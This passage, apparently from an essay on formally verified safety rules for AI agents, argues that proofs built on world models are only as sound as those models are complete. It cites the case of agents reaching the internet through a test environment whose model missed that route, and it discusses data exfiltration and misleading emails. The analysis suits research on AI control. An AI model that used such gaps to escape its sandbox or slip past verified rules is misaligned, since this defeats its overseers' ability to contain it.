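Advocates can answer that a world model only has to include everything that can happen, without predicting what will. Baheri and Wei's lists of possible next states work this way. Such a model is easier to build, but someone still has to know that it is complete. For example, someone could have modelled OpenAI's test environment with a package service that could only deliver packages, and then validly proved from that model that the agents couldn't reach the internet.

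This objection is more serious for some harms than for others. For Rule 2, the world model needs to cover the ways the company's money can reach a recipient, and the company can reduce these to one account with a limit at the bank. For Rule 1, the model has to cover every route by which data can leave. This is harder, but it is still a question about machines that the company can inspect and partly disconnect. A rule against emails that mislead a client would need a model of what the client already believes and how the client will read the text. For such a rule, the controller's states could at most record a judge's opinion, and the proof would have to assume that the opinion is right.
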